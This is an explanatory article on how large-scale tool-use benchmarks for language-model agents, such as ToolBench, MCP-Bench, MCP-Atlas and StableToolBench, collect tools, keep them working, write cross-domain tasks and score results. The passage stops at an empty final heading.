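# Large-scale tool-use benchmarks: how ToolBench, MCP-Bench and their successors test tool discovery and cross-domain work

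## What a large-scale tool-use benchmark is made of

A tool-use benchmark is a standard test of how well a language model can use outside software such as maps, weather services, databases and calculators. The model gets a request, a set of functions it can call and a limited number of steps, and a grader scores what it did. Large-scale benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of functions, so they can also test whether the model can work out which ones a request needs, which small benchmarks skip.

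The main examples are ToolBench (2023), with 16,464 functions from an online marketplace; MCP-Bench (2025), with 250 functions; and MCP-Atlas (2026). The last two use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs offer functions to models in a common format. Developers compare models by their scores on these benchmarks, and what the scores measure depends on how the designers built each one.

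### Tools, schemas and calls

A *tool* is a function that a model can call by name with parameters. The Model Context Protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), gives `get_weather` as a simple example. Its definition consists of a name, a line of description for the model to read, and a *schema*, which lists the parameters and their types in machine-readable form. The schema for `get_weather` has one required parameter, `location`, which is text giving a city name or zip code.

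Other schemas are stricter. MCP-Bench's catalogue includes `bp_children`, a calculator that ranks a child's blood pressure against other children's. Its six required parameters include an age in whole years from 1 to 17, a height from 50 to 250 centimetres and a sex that must be one of two permitted words. A program can check a call against this schema and reject an age of 40, but it can't detect that the model entered 130 for a child who is 103 centimetres tall. Much of the difficulty in scoring tool use comes from calls like this, which fit the schema but are still wrong.

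A *tool call* is structured text in which the model gives the tool's name and its parameter values, for instance `get_weather` with `location` set to New York. Ordinary software, not the model, reads that text, runs the function and adds the result (72°F, partly cloudy) to the model's input.

ToolBench uses these words differently. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls each function an *API* and uses "tool" for a group of related APIs, so ToolBench has 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs. The API count is the one comparable to other benchmarks' tool counts. However, *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares ToolBench's 3,451 tools with its own 250 in a table of earlier benchmarks, although each of the 250 is a single function.

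### The agent loop

One call rarely settles a request. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The software that runs the loop, with its prompts, limits and tool interface, is the *harness*. In MCP-Bench a round goes like this:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task, the list of available tools and the results so far. It replies in a fixed format with its reasoning, a yes or no on whether to continue, and the calls that it wants to make.
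2. **Call.** The harness makes all the calls of that round at the same time.
3. **Read.** The results go back into the model's input. Some tools return very long outputs, so a language model condenses them first.
4. **Continue or stop.** The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after 20 rounds. The harness then prompts the model once more, for a final answer based on everything it has collected.

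In Wang and colleagues' notation, with $s_t$ for what the agent has in front of it at round $t$, $a_t$ for its planned calls and $o_t$ for the condensed results:

$$a_t = \pi_{\text{plan}}(s_t), \qquad o_t = \pi_{\text{compress}}(\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Update}(s_t, o_t)$$

The list of all pairs $(a_t, o_t)$ is the *trajectory*, the record of what the agent did. Scorers often grade it along with the answer.

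In ToolBench's basic loop, by contrast, the model makes one call per step, after writing a short "thought", and ends the run by calling one of two special functions, one to give a final answer and one to give up. Such details can affect a score, so a benchmark score always reflects the harness as well as the model. If MCP-Bench's condensing step drops the line about showers from a campground's description, even a capable model can't report it. And because MCP-Bench runs the calls of one round together, none of them can use another's result, so a model that plans badly uses up its rounds.

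### What MCP standardises

Anthropic (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, presented MCP as a way to spare developers from writing a custom connection for every new data source. Under MCP, whoever runs a service writes one *MCP server*, a program that offers a set of related tools, and any application that supports the standard can use it. The core of the protocol consists of three exchanges.

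- **Listing.** The application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and schema of each tool.
- **Calling.** The application sends `tools/call` with a tool name and arguments.
- **Returning results.** The server sends back text, images, audio or structured data, with a flag that marks whether the call failed.

When a tool call fails, the model often gets information it can use to correct the call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, calling a tool that does not exist produces only a protocol error. If the tool exists but rejects the input, for example because a departure date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The application should show this result to the model so that it can try again. An MCP benchmark can therefore also test how well a model recovers from failed calls.

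MCP dropped sessions in a July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server cannot rely on the protocol to link one request to the next. For example, a tool that opens a shopping basket has to return an identifier, which the model must repeat in every later call about the basket.

MCP has no rule for how a model should choose tools or how many tools an application should show it. In benchmarks, *tool discovery* means finding which tools a task needs when the request does not name them, whereas the MCP specification uses "discovery" for listing all the tools on one server. Tool names can also clash, since they need to be unique only within a server. Two servers in MCP-Bench, one for biomedical research and one for cryptocurrency exchanges, each have a tool named `search`, so the harness has the model write the server's name before the tool's.

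MCP appeals to benchmark designers mainly because it gives them many servers to draw on. Soria Parra counted 10,000 active servers a year after the launch (*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

### The four parts, in one camping trip

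A benchmark of this type has a tool catalogue, a set of tasks, a harness and a scorer. One of MCP-Bench's 104 tasks shows how they fit together. Someone in San Jose is planning three days of camping in Yosemite and writes a long, chatty message asking for help. They want the three best campgrounds that have real comforts, are open on their dates and have no alerts, along with the drive to each. For the campground they choose as a base, they want the nearest visitor centre's hours, directions there and the elevation. They also ask for the weather and a nearby shop in case they run out of snacks.

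**The catalogue** is the 250 tools on 28 servers. This request draws on three of the servers, Google Maps, Weather Data and National Parks.

**The task** is the message, which names no server and no tool. Wang and colleagues list the tools that are useful for it without saying which one answers which part, but the tools' descriptions make most of the pairing plain:

| What the camper wants | Tool | Server |
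|---|---|---|
| Campgrounds with showers and drinking water | `getCampgrounds` | National Parks |
| Current alerts and closures | `getAlerts` | National Parks |
| Distance and driving time from San Jose | `maps_distance_matrix` | Google Maps |
| Visitor centre hours | `getVisitorCenters` | National Parks |
| Directions to the visitor centre | `maps_directions` | Google Maps |
| Elevation of the base camp | `maps_elevation` | Google Maps |
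| Three-day forecast | `get_weather_forecast_tool` | Weather Data |
| Grocery shop within about 5 km | `search_nearby` | Google Maps |

The order matters too. The agent can fetch the forecast at any time, but it has to find the campgrounds before it can measure the drive to them, so even a perfect run takes more than one round. This is a *cross-domain task* because the map queries need the park service's data.

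The camper asks for "turn-by-turn directions", and the paper's description of `maps_directions` contains nearly the same phrase, so a model could make some progress by matching words. Real campers might well write that way, but leaving out the tool names does not by itself make the tools hard to find.

**The harness** runs the loop described above, with its 20-round limit. Besides the three servers that the task needs, it attaches ten others whose tools are *distractors*, which the agent can call but the task does not need.

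**The scorer** uses a program to check the tool calls and an *LLM judge*, a language model, to grade the answer and the trajectory. A fixed answer key would not work because the forecast and the list of closures change from day to day.

### Three sizes that are easy to confuse

A benchmark's reported size is usually the size of its catalogue, which is every tool it contains. The *candidate set* is the smaller group of tools that the agent can see or reach in one task, and the task usually needs fewer tools still. How hard it is to find the right tools depends far more on the size of the candidate set and the number of tools needed than on the size of the catalogue.

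| | MCP-Bench, Yosemite task | ToolBench, multi-tool task in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 250 | 16,464 |
| Candidate set | 17 on the three relevant servers, plus more than 100 distractors | at most 15 |
| Tools for the task | 15 marked as useful | some or all of the candidates |

To write a multi-tool task for ToolBench, Qin and colleagues sampled two to five groups of APIs, took at most three APIs from each, and had ChatGPT invent a request that used them. In the main experiments, they gave each model those same APIs as *oracle tools*, which are tools labelled as the right ones for the task and handed to the agent so that it need not find them. The model still had a little selecting to do, because the sample could include a few APIs that the request didn't need. But at least 16,449 of the 16,464 APIs were unavailable to it on any such task. The exception was one run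 in which a separate search program picked five APIs for their own model, ToolLLaMA.

A benchmark can have an enormous catalogue of tools and test almost no discovery. A large catalogue does let designers write a wide variety of tasks and test a model on APIs it never saw in training. But the main pass rates on ToolBench are evidence of how well models use tools, and reveal very little about how well they find them.

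The Yosemite agent has a harder search, because only about one in eight of the tools it sees is useful. Even that overstates the share, because the 15 tools counted as useful include `getEvents`, though the camper never asks about events. The eight tools in the table above cover the explicit requests, perhaps with one or two more to look up coordinates or a park code. The number of calls is a separate count, because an agent can call the same tool many times. On MCP-Bench's multi-server tasks, OpenAI's o3 made about 34 calls on average and GPT-5 about 82.

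### Broad and narrow benchmarks, and a short history

A *broad* benchmark has tools from many unrelated subject areas, and its tasks may combine them. A *narrow* one covers a single area, such as customer service for one kind of business.

The first large tool datasets date from 2023, and several were used to train models as well as test them. By Qin and colleagues' count, API-Bank had 53 APIs and 274 examples. APIBench had 1,645 APIs and about 17,000 examples, but its calls were never run. ToolBench had 16,464 APIs and 126,486 examples. (An unrelated 2023 dataset with 232 APIs is also named ToolBench.) Wang and colleagues object that APIs from such collections do separate jobs and rarely fit together, so tasks are reduced to a few calls or artificial chains. τ-bench had only 28 tools in two domains, but their inputs and outputs matched better. After Anthropic released MCP in November 2024,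 designers could use servers whose tools already belonged together. The first benchmarks to do so, in 2025, were small, with 19 tools in MCPEval and 42 in MCP-RADAR. MCP-Bench followed the same year with 250, and MCP-Atlas followed in 2026. Catalogues have shrunk since ToolBench, but the number of tools given to the agent has grown, from at most 15 in ToolBench's main multi-tool tests to more than 100 in MCP-Bench.

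## Collecting the tools and keeping them working

Large benchmarks mostly use tools that other people have built, because writing hundreds or thousands of them would take too long. But the owners can change those tools or switch them off.

### How ToolBench got its 16,464 APIs

ToolBench's tools came from RapidAPI Hub, an online marketplace where developers publish APIs and one key gives access to thousands of them. Qin and colleagues, who use "tool" to mean a group of APIs, crawled 10,853 tools containing 53,190 APIs. For each API they saved the description, the parameters, sample code and an example response. RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather.

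Many of the APIs were broken or slow. Qin and colleagues called each one and dropped those that failed. They then looked at example responses and dropped APIs that were consistently slow or that returned error messages or raw HTML. That left 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs, about 31% of the APIs they had crawled. These criteria catch APIs that have stopped working, but not necessarily ones that return wrong information, such as a currency converter with last year's exchange rates.

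Some API responses were too long for the models of 2023. ToolLLaMA, Qin and colleagues' own model, could take in only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including the request, the API documentation and every result so far. To shorten the responses, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT look at one example response for each API and pick out the unimportant fields. When a response ran over 1,024 tokens, the harness removed those fields. If the response was still too long, the harness kept only the first 1,024 tokens.

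Qin and colleagues' human checkers found that the shortened responses kept the important information. But cutting at a fixed length makes the result depend on the order of the data. If an API lists 60 hotels alphabetically and the cheapest comes near the end, it may be cut.

### Choosing MCP servers

The MCP benchmarks use servers that developers had already published. MCP-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, uses 28 live servers covering eleven subject areas, with 250 tools in total. Three of the servers, for biomedical research, scientific computing and medical calculations, have 83 of those tools between them, while others, such as a film recommender, have only one.

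Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, picked 36 servers with 220 tools. They looked for stable, well-documented servers with several related tools each, so that every task could include plausible wrong choices. Their paper also compares MCP-Atlas with eight other MCP benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPEval | 5 | 19 | 676 |
| MCPMark | 5 | about 50 | 127 |
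| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 |
| MCP-RADAR | 42 (doubtful) | not given | 507 |
| MCPVerse | 65 | 552 | not given |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 |

Wang and colleagues give the same figures for MCP-Bench, and *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also has 95 tasks. The MCP-RADAR row is less certain because Bandi and colleagues list 42 servers and no tool count, while Wang and colleagues list 42 tools in nine domains. One of the two papers has probably put the number in the wrong column.

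A bigger catalogue doesn't mean that the tasks use more of it. Even if no two tasks shared a tool, LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks would have to use an average of five or six tools each to cover all 527. MCP-Atlas has fewer than half as many tools but ten times as many tasks, so it can test each tool in more situations.

All of these catalogues are tiny samples of the tools available. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 MCP tools, while Toolathlon has the most in the table with 604, or about 0.3 per cent of that number.

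### How live tools break repeatability

A live tool gets its results from a service that can change, so the same benchmark can give different scores in March and September. If the service has shut down, the call returns an error. If it has renamed a parameter or changed its response format, calls that used to work can fail.

Services also limit how many calls an account can make. Bandi and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks each. The reference solutions for these tasks average 9.8 steps, so a full evaluation takes roughly 200,000 calls if the models need about as many steps as the reference solutions.

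New data, such as a campground closure in the Yosemite task, can change the right answer without causing any error.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how far ToolBench's API catalogue had decayed. They had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs, made the calls with the access key ToolBench provides, and sorted the responses by keywords such as "rate limit" and "not found".

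| Result of the call | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection, including timeouts and quotas | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Changed parameters | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

By this count 55.6% of the APIs failed, but that overstates the decay because it includes parsing errors. Those errors came from mistakes in processing the local copies of the API documentation, which Guo and colleagues have since fixed, and they don't show that a service was down. Without them, 4,906 of the remaining 12,217 APIs failed, or 40%. Some of those failures may have been temporary, and a badly written call can be mistaken for a changed parameter. Even so, 40% is a lot for a catalogue that had been filtered for working APIs only months earlier. The test also could not detect APIs that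 still worked but returned different data.

Failures on this scale affect scores. When Guo and colleagues switched off up to half of the tools that still worked, the models' scores fell substantially. They also reran ToolLLaMA on a group of single-tool tasks, and it passed 34%, compared with the 57% that Qin and colleagues had reported, although the grading also varied from run to run.

### StableToolBench's cache and simulator

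To fix this, Guo and colleagues put a *virtual API server* between the agent and RapidAPI. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks in a cache of earlier responses. If the cache has a response for the same API with the same arguments, the agent gets that one.
2. Otherwise, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response, based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples from the cache.

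The server then caches the new response, whether real or made up, so an invented exchange rate can become the permanent answer to that call.

The cache held 164,980 responses by February 2024. A call is a hit only if an earlier agent made the same call with the same arguments. About 97% of calls were hits for the four combinations of model and method whose earlier runs had gone into the cache, and between 76% and 91% were hits for newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With an earlier copy of the cache that had 92% of the entries, the rate for all these agents was only about 35%, so the most recent entries made most of the difference. An agent that works in a new way will probably get more made-up responses, and Guo and colleagues say they are unsure how well the cache will work for future methods.

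The virtual server made scores stable. When Guo and colleagues again switched off half of the working tools, GPT-4's score barely changed, going from 69.7% to 69.9%.

Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and couldn't reliably tell which were real. In a separate check, a human evaluator judged that 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the API's documentation.

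Both tests measure whether a response is plausible, not whether it is true. Guo and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a simulated weather service that can return any reasonable temperature instead of the real one. That is enough to test whether an agent can call a weather tool and report the result. Plausible responses aren't enough for a task with a known answer, and they can also cause trouble when several tools have to agree. If one made-up response puts a hotel in Lyon and another gives it coordinates in Paris, no agent can plan the trip.

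The simulator is also unrealistically helpful. Its prompt requires GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and to write something useful even if most of the real examples are error messages.

### MirrorAPI

In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate APIs by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on pairs of calls and responses.

To get the pairs, the researchers crawled RapidAPI again and kept the APIs that worked. A language model invented situations in which someone might use each API, then wrote calls to fit them. The researchers made 200 calls to each API and discarded most of the failed ones. They kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect parameters so that MirrorAPI would learn to reject such calls. GPT-4o then wrote extra examples, partly for APIs that had little data.

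This gave 95,272 training pairs from 7,437 APIs. For about 44,000 of the pairs, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote an explanation of how the API might have produced its response, and MirrorAPI also trained on these explanations. The idea was that documentation leaves out much of how an API behaves.

Guo and colleagues compared MirrorAPI's responses with real ones using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two responses share, and cosine similarity, which uses a language model to compare their overall content. Identical responses would score 100 on both.

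| Calls in the test | MirrorAPI: BLEU | MirrorAPI: cosine | GPT-4o: BLEU | GPT-4o: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, APIs seen in training | 74–86 | 89–94 | 10–15 | 53–56 |
| Successful calls, new APIs | 36 | 70 | 13 | 63 |
| Failed calls, new APIs | 90 | 94 | 11 | 36 |

MirrorAPI is good at imitating APIs it was trained on, and at imitating error messages, which tend to be similar. For successful calls to new APIs, it is only somewhat better than GPT-4o. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated how well responses followed the documentation and the request, and on these calls o1-preview scored 7.7 out of 10 to MirrorAPI's 6.9. This isn't surprising, since documentation gives the format of a share-price response but not today's price.

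MirrorAPI also did poorly at first on the calls that agents make in StableToolBench, with a BLEU score of 27. Guo and colleagues then trained it further on more than 110,000 responses from the cache, and the resulting model, MirrorAPI-Cache, scored 85 on held-out responses. The best results therefore come from training on the benchmark's own calls, so a new benchmark would need its own data.

Above all, agents in a benchmark should get the same scores with simulated tools as with real ones. Too many of ToolBench's original APIs had stopped working to allow a fair test, so Guo and colleagues wrote 158 new tasks and ran three models on them. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to scores with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. However, they had removed any task with a broken tool, so the comparison doesn't cover what happens when real services fail.

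### Real errors or repeatable answers

Simulated tools make a benchmark repeatable, but they remove some of the difficulty of using real ones. Real services sometimes fail, and a good agent has to notice and try something else.

Simulating tools can change which methods look best. In ToolBench's original experiments, ChatGPT passed 40% of tasks with the basic loop and 65% with a search method that let it abandon a failed attempt and try another. With MirrorAPI-Cache, GPT-4o passed 32% with a basic loop and 31% with the search method. Guo and colleagues think the search method's advantage shrank because there were fewer failed calls to recover from. The models and graders also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation. But a developer who relied on simulated tools could easily conclude that error recovery isn't worthwhile.

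Live tools make scores depend more on luck. An agent can fail a task because a service is down for ten minutes, while another passes the same task an hour later. If every model runs in the same week, much of this variation averages out over hundreds of tasks. Averaging doesn't fix comparisons between a new model's score and one from six months ago, because the services may have changed permanently.

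MCP-Atlas uses live services but controls the software around them. Each server runs in a *container*, a package with the program and everything it needs to run. The container can contact only the outside services that the server needs, and the harness restarts it between tasks so that leftover files can't affect the next task. Bandi and colleagues also *pin* the versions by recording a fingerprint of each container, so anyone who repeats the test can use exactly the same one.

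Pinning a server's code normally fixes its tool names, schemas and descriptions. It also fixes a calculator's answers, because the calculator runs entirely inside the container. But a weather server mostly passes requests to an outside service and returns the response, so the same code and the same call can give a different temperature tomorrow. Pinning can also cause failures, because if the outside service changes its login rules, an old version of the server may stop working when an updated one would have worked.

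Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the services as they were in May 2026, and that a few tasks may become impossible or trivial. They plan to publish new scores when they detect changes. They also asked the task writers to use information that would stay valid during the evaluation.

One of their sample tasks asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper and details of the advertising campaigns with the highest engagement that started between 2015 and 2023. The start dates are in the past and shouldn't change, although the abstract could still be revised. Answers to questions about the past are less likely to change than answers about the present, but people often want tools because they need current information, such as tomorrow's forecast or the price of a flight.

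### Misleading descriptions

A tool can work correctly and still have a bad description. This matters because an agent usually can't see a tool's code and has to decide whether to use it based on its name, description and schema.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 public MCP servers that they had collected in March 2025. (They are a different team from the one behind MCP-Bench.) They used GPT-4o mini to compare the tools' descriptions with their code, and found these problems most often:

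| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing description of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |

The repeated names, which the paper puts at 73% of the collection, are less serious than they look. Many are generic, such as `read_file`, and a harness can tell them apart by adding the server's name, as MCP-Bench's does. A wrong parameter description is worse because a model can follow it exactly and still get a wrong result, for example if the description asks for a height in centimetres and the code expects inches.

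Wang, Li and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions change which tools a model picks. They took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars, and rewrote the descriptions for one server in each group. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could affect the choice. GPT-4o mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference.

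A separate experiment tested what makes a tool description effective. Saying clearly what the tool does and when to use it helped most, raising the rate at which the model picked the tool from 6.2% to 17.8%. Describing its behaviour and parameters accurately raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%. Removing unnecessary words made little difference.

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* also found that editing a tool's description can greatly increase how often models use it when alternatives are available.

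Wang, Li and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, so it's hard to know how much of this applies to stronger models. Their main experiment also doesn't show that bad descriptions make agents fail, because all five servers in each group could do the job. In a benchmark, though, often only some of the tools work, so an agent that picks the one with the best description may pick the wrong one.

A model's score therefore depends partly on how well other people wrote the tool descriptions. RapidAPI, the source of ToolBench's tools, has the same problem. When Guo and colleagues collected data there for MirrorAPI, they found so much poor documentation that they filtered out responses that didn't match the documentation. Benchmark designers could rewrite the descriptions, but then the test would be less like real use. Bandi and colleagues chose well-documented servers instead, which probably makes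 MCP-Atlas's tools easier to find and use than a random selection of public ones.

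## Writing tasks that span several domains

Each benchmark needs requests for agents to carry out with its tools. Language models wrote these requests for ToolBench and MCP-Bench, while human experts wrote them for MCP-Atlas. Who writes a request affects whether it makes sense and whether an agent has to carry information from one subject area to another.

### ToolBench: pick the APIs, then invent a reason to use them

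Qin and colleagues worked backwards from the tools:

1. **Pick some APIs.** For single-tool requests, they went through the tools (groups of APIs) one at a time. For multi-tool requests, they took tools from the same RapidAPI category or collection. Collections are narrower groupings, such as database APIs, and RapidAPI has more than 500 of them. Random picks from the whole catalogue often had nothing to do with each other.
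2. **Add examples.** People wrote 12 sets of example requests for single tools and 36 for several tools. Each prompt included three of these at random, along with the documentation for the chosen APIs.
3. **Write the requests.** ChatGPT wrote ten at a time and listed the APIs that each would use. It had to make up details such as addresses and company names, and to avoid naming the APIs.
4. **Filter.** The researchers dropped any request for which ChatGPT had listed an API that wasn't in the sample.

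| Type of request | Number |
|---|---|
| Several APIs from one tool | 87,413 |
| Several tools from one category | 84,815 |
| Several tools from one collection | 25,251 |

The prompt for multi-tool requests includes an example for ChatGPT to imitate. In it, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, so they ask for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in downtown Houston. Only the story connects the three tools, and an agent could find the hotel without looking up the cat facts.

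The human-written examples have similar problems. In one, the user wants cricket articles about the health benefits of sport, and also the chemical elements associated with exercise. In another, the user wants hotels near a birthday party, but none of the APIs listed with the example can find hotels, so ChatGPT was learning from a request that the tools couldn't fully satisfy.

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to measure how common such faults were in about 125,000 ToolBench training requests and in ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset whose requests need at most two related tools.

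| Fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary details missing | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Parts that don't belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Not solvable with the tools provided | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| At least one of these | 47.3% | 27.2% |

The gap is widest for requests whose parts don't belong together, as one would expect if combining unrelated tools causes the trouble. These percentages are rough, because ChatGPT's judgment of whether a ToolBench request had any fault matched the human judgment in only 72% of 50 examples.

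Iskander and colleagues also read 674 of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests themselves. They repaired some of the faulty ones and discarded the rest, 38% of those they read, which left 420. One repaired request had asked for classic films for a family movie night and then for the latest versions of three programming languages, for a cousin. When a test set contains requests like these, it's hard to tell whether an agent failed because it is weak or because the request was faulty.

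### MCP-Bench: find a chain, then hide it

Wang and colleagues also started from the tools, but they looked for *dependency chains*, in which one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. They wrote the tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is also the benchmark's judge.

1. **Find chains.** The model reads the descriptions of all the tools on one, two or three servers and works out which outputs could feed which inputs. For example, a search tool returns the identifier that a download tool needs. The model can also invent links to suit a scenario, such as a result that decides which tool to call next.
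2. **Write a detailed task.** The task has to use every server and be as complex as possible. It must contain all the values the agent will need, and it can't refer to outside files or websites. Dates have to be relative, such as "next 7 days", so that the task doesn't expire.
3. **Rate the task.** The model scores it from 1 to 10 for solvability and for usefulness. The researchers discard tasks that score below 9 for solvability or below 5 for usefulness.
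4. **Rewrite it.** The model turns the task into a chatty message with no tool names, platform names or list of steps. An order to search for recent papers on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, becomes a question from someone who is giving a presentation next week. Numbers needed for a calculation stay in.
5. **Inspect it.** People check that the task is realistic, that an agent can carry it out, and that the analysis of its dependencies is reasonable.

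The bar for usefulness is low. The rating prompt defines a 4 or 5 as a task with limited practical value that is mostly an academic exercise, so a task can pass the filter even if hardly anyone would want the answer.

The rewriting doesn't always remove the names either. In one published task, a student preparing a talk on ancient Egyptian chairs at the Metropolitan Museum wants to know what Wikipedia has on the subject, and the task's two servers are called Metropolitan Museum and Wikipedia. Another task, about setting up a programming environment, mentions Home Manager and nix-darwin, and its tools include `home_manager_search` and `darwin_search`.

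The rewritten messages also resemble each other. Six of the nine that Wang and colleagues print end with the same two-sentence request for concrete data and verifiable sources.

Of the resulting 104 tasks, 56 use one server, 30 use two and 18 use three. The 48 multi-server tasks come from 15 pairs and 9 triples of servers, with two tasks for each. The 28 servers could form 378 pairs, so the benchmark covers only 4% of them. Many of the other pairs would make no sense, but results from so few combinations may not carry over to new ones.

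### MCP-Atlas: experts and five layers of checking

Bandi and colleagues had experts write and verify 1,000 tasks. Each task took an average of 4.6 hours, which adds up to more than two years of full-time work for one person.

The experts had to write requests that required tools and had a clear answer. The wording had to be natural and give no hint of the intended solution. Bandi and colleagues also encouraged requests that refer to things indirectly, so the agent has to work out what they are. For each task, the expert chose the tools the agent would see, including distractors, and wrote a reference solution and a final answer based on what the tools returned.

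The tasks then went through five layers of checking:

1. **Run the solution.** An expert carries out the reference solution with the real tools. This shows that at least one solution works.
2. **Review by a domain expert.** A specialist checks that the task is correct and solvable.
3. **Check for leaked names.** Another reviewer looks for tool and server names in the request.
4. **Automated check.** A language model checks that the solution is consistent and that the list of facts used for scoring is complete.
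5. **Spot checks.** People audit a random sample.

Running the solution is a much stronger test of solvability than a language model's rating, because a tool can look suitable from its description but fail to return the right field. The check for names is narrower, since a request can pass it and still repeat wording from a tool's description, as the camper's "turn-by-turn directions" did.

Some problems still get through. The sample advertising task asks for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate", though three campaigns tie. The scoring list includes the dates and localities of all three. A careful agent will report the tie, but the request is less clear than the writing rules require.

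In MCP-Atlas, 98.6% of tasks need two or more servers. About 52% need exactly two, 38% need three and 9% need four or more. By this measure, MCP-Atlas focuses far more on combining servers than MCP-Bench, where 54% of tasks use only one.

### Cross-domain tasks and separate errands

A task is cross-domain when a result from one subject area determines a call in another. The agent might use the result as a parameter, such as a campground's location, or to decide whether to make the call at all. The number of servers a task requires doesn't show whether its calls depend on each other in this way.

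One way to test whether a task combines several domains is to imagine giving each domain to a different person. If they can all make their tool calls without talking to each other, the task is really a set of separate tasks.

| Task | Subject areas | Does a result in one area determine a call in another? |
|---|---|---|
| Camping in Yosemite (MCP-Bench) | Parks, maps, weather | Yes. The agent has to find the campgrounds before it can look up the drives. |
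| Party for a cat (ToolBench) | Cats, basketball, hotels | No. |
| Egyptian chairs (MCP-Bench) | Museum, encyclopedia | No, but the answer compares the chair's materials with those in the article. |
| Patient's health (MCP-Bench) | Medicine, fruit | No. The request already names the fruit. |
| Investment portfolio (MCP-Bench) | Mathematics only | No. The calls depend on each other, but both servers do mathematics. |
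| Advertising research (MCP-Atlas) | Research papers, company records | No. |

In the patient task, a doctor asks for several medical scores for a 60-year-old woman and then for the nutrition facts for an apple and a banana. The fruit lookup doesn't depend on any of the scores. The task passed inspection even though Wang and colleagues had told o4-mini to create dependencies between servers and had people check the results.

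The portfolio task has the opposite problem, in that its steps depend on each other but an agent could do well on it without knowing anything outside mathematics. The agent has to calculate a number from a matrix and then choose between two methods depending on whether the number is over 100. The task uses two servers, but both steps are mathematical. Several of MCP-Bench's other server combinations are also close to a single subject, such as a unit converter with a calculator, or two sources of cryptocurrency prices.

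In the advertising task, the search for the paper and the search for the campaigns are independent. The only dependency is within the company's records, where the agent has to find the right database before querying it. Bandi and colleagues report that in most of their tasks, later calls use earlier results. But those links can lie within a single server, as they do here, so the 98.6% figure is an upper limit on the share of truly cross-domain tasks, and the real share could be much lower.

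Tasks that combine unrelated requests are still worth testing, because people do put such requests in one message, and the agent has to pick tools from several domains and remember everything the user wanted. But these tasks don't test whether an agent will notice that the parks server returns a campground's coordinates in a format the maps server doesn't accept. A benchmark could mark which calls in its reference solutions use results from another domain, then report tasks with such calls separately from those without them.

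### Building the dependency in

Some designers start from a question that already has several steps. In *ToolHop*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that collecting tools first and writing requests later doesn't ensure that the tools depend on each other. They split 995 multi-step questions from an existing dataset into smaller questions, then used GPT-4o to help create a tool for each smaller question, giving 3,912 tools in all.

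One question asks for the day of the week on which the English inventor of a particular oil engine was born. The first tool finds the inventor, Herbert Akroyd Stuart. The second uses his name to find his date of birth, 28 January 1864, and the third uses that date to find the day, Thursday. Every question needs three to seven tools.

This method guarantees a chain, but the tools are artificial. GPT-4o was given each small question and its answer, and had to write code that returned that answer. Such a tool may not work when asked about any other inventor, so ToolHop is a weak test of how agents cope with real services.

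*VAKRA* (2026) describes a pipeline that links any two existing APIs where the output of one can be an input to the other, then follows the links to produce chains of one to three steps. A language model merges the questions for the individual steps into a single question.

Even with a guaranteed chain, an agent may be able to skip steps because it already knows the answer. Ye and colleagues gave 14 models the ToolHop questions without any tools, and the models answered 20% correctly on average. GPT-4o got 23% without tools and 49% with them. *VAKRA* guards against a different shortcut, which is answering from the wrong source. Some of its questions need both documents and APIs, so a filter removes documents that could answer an API question and drops document questions that the APIs could answer.

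### How far the tasks resemble real requests

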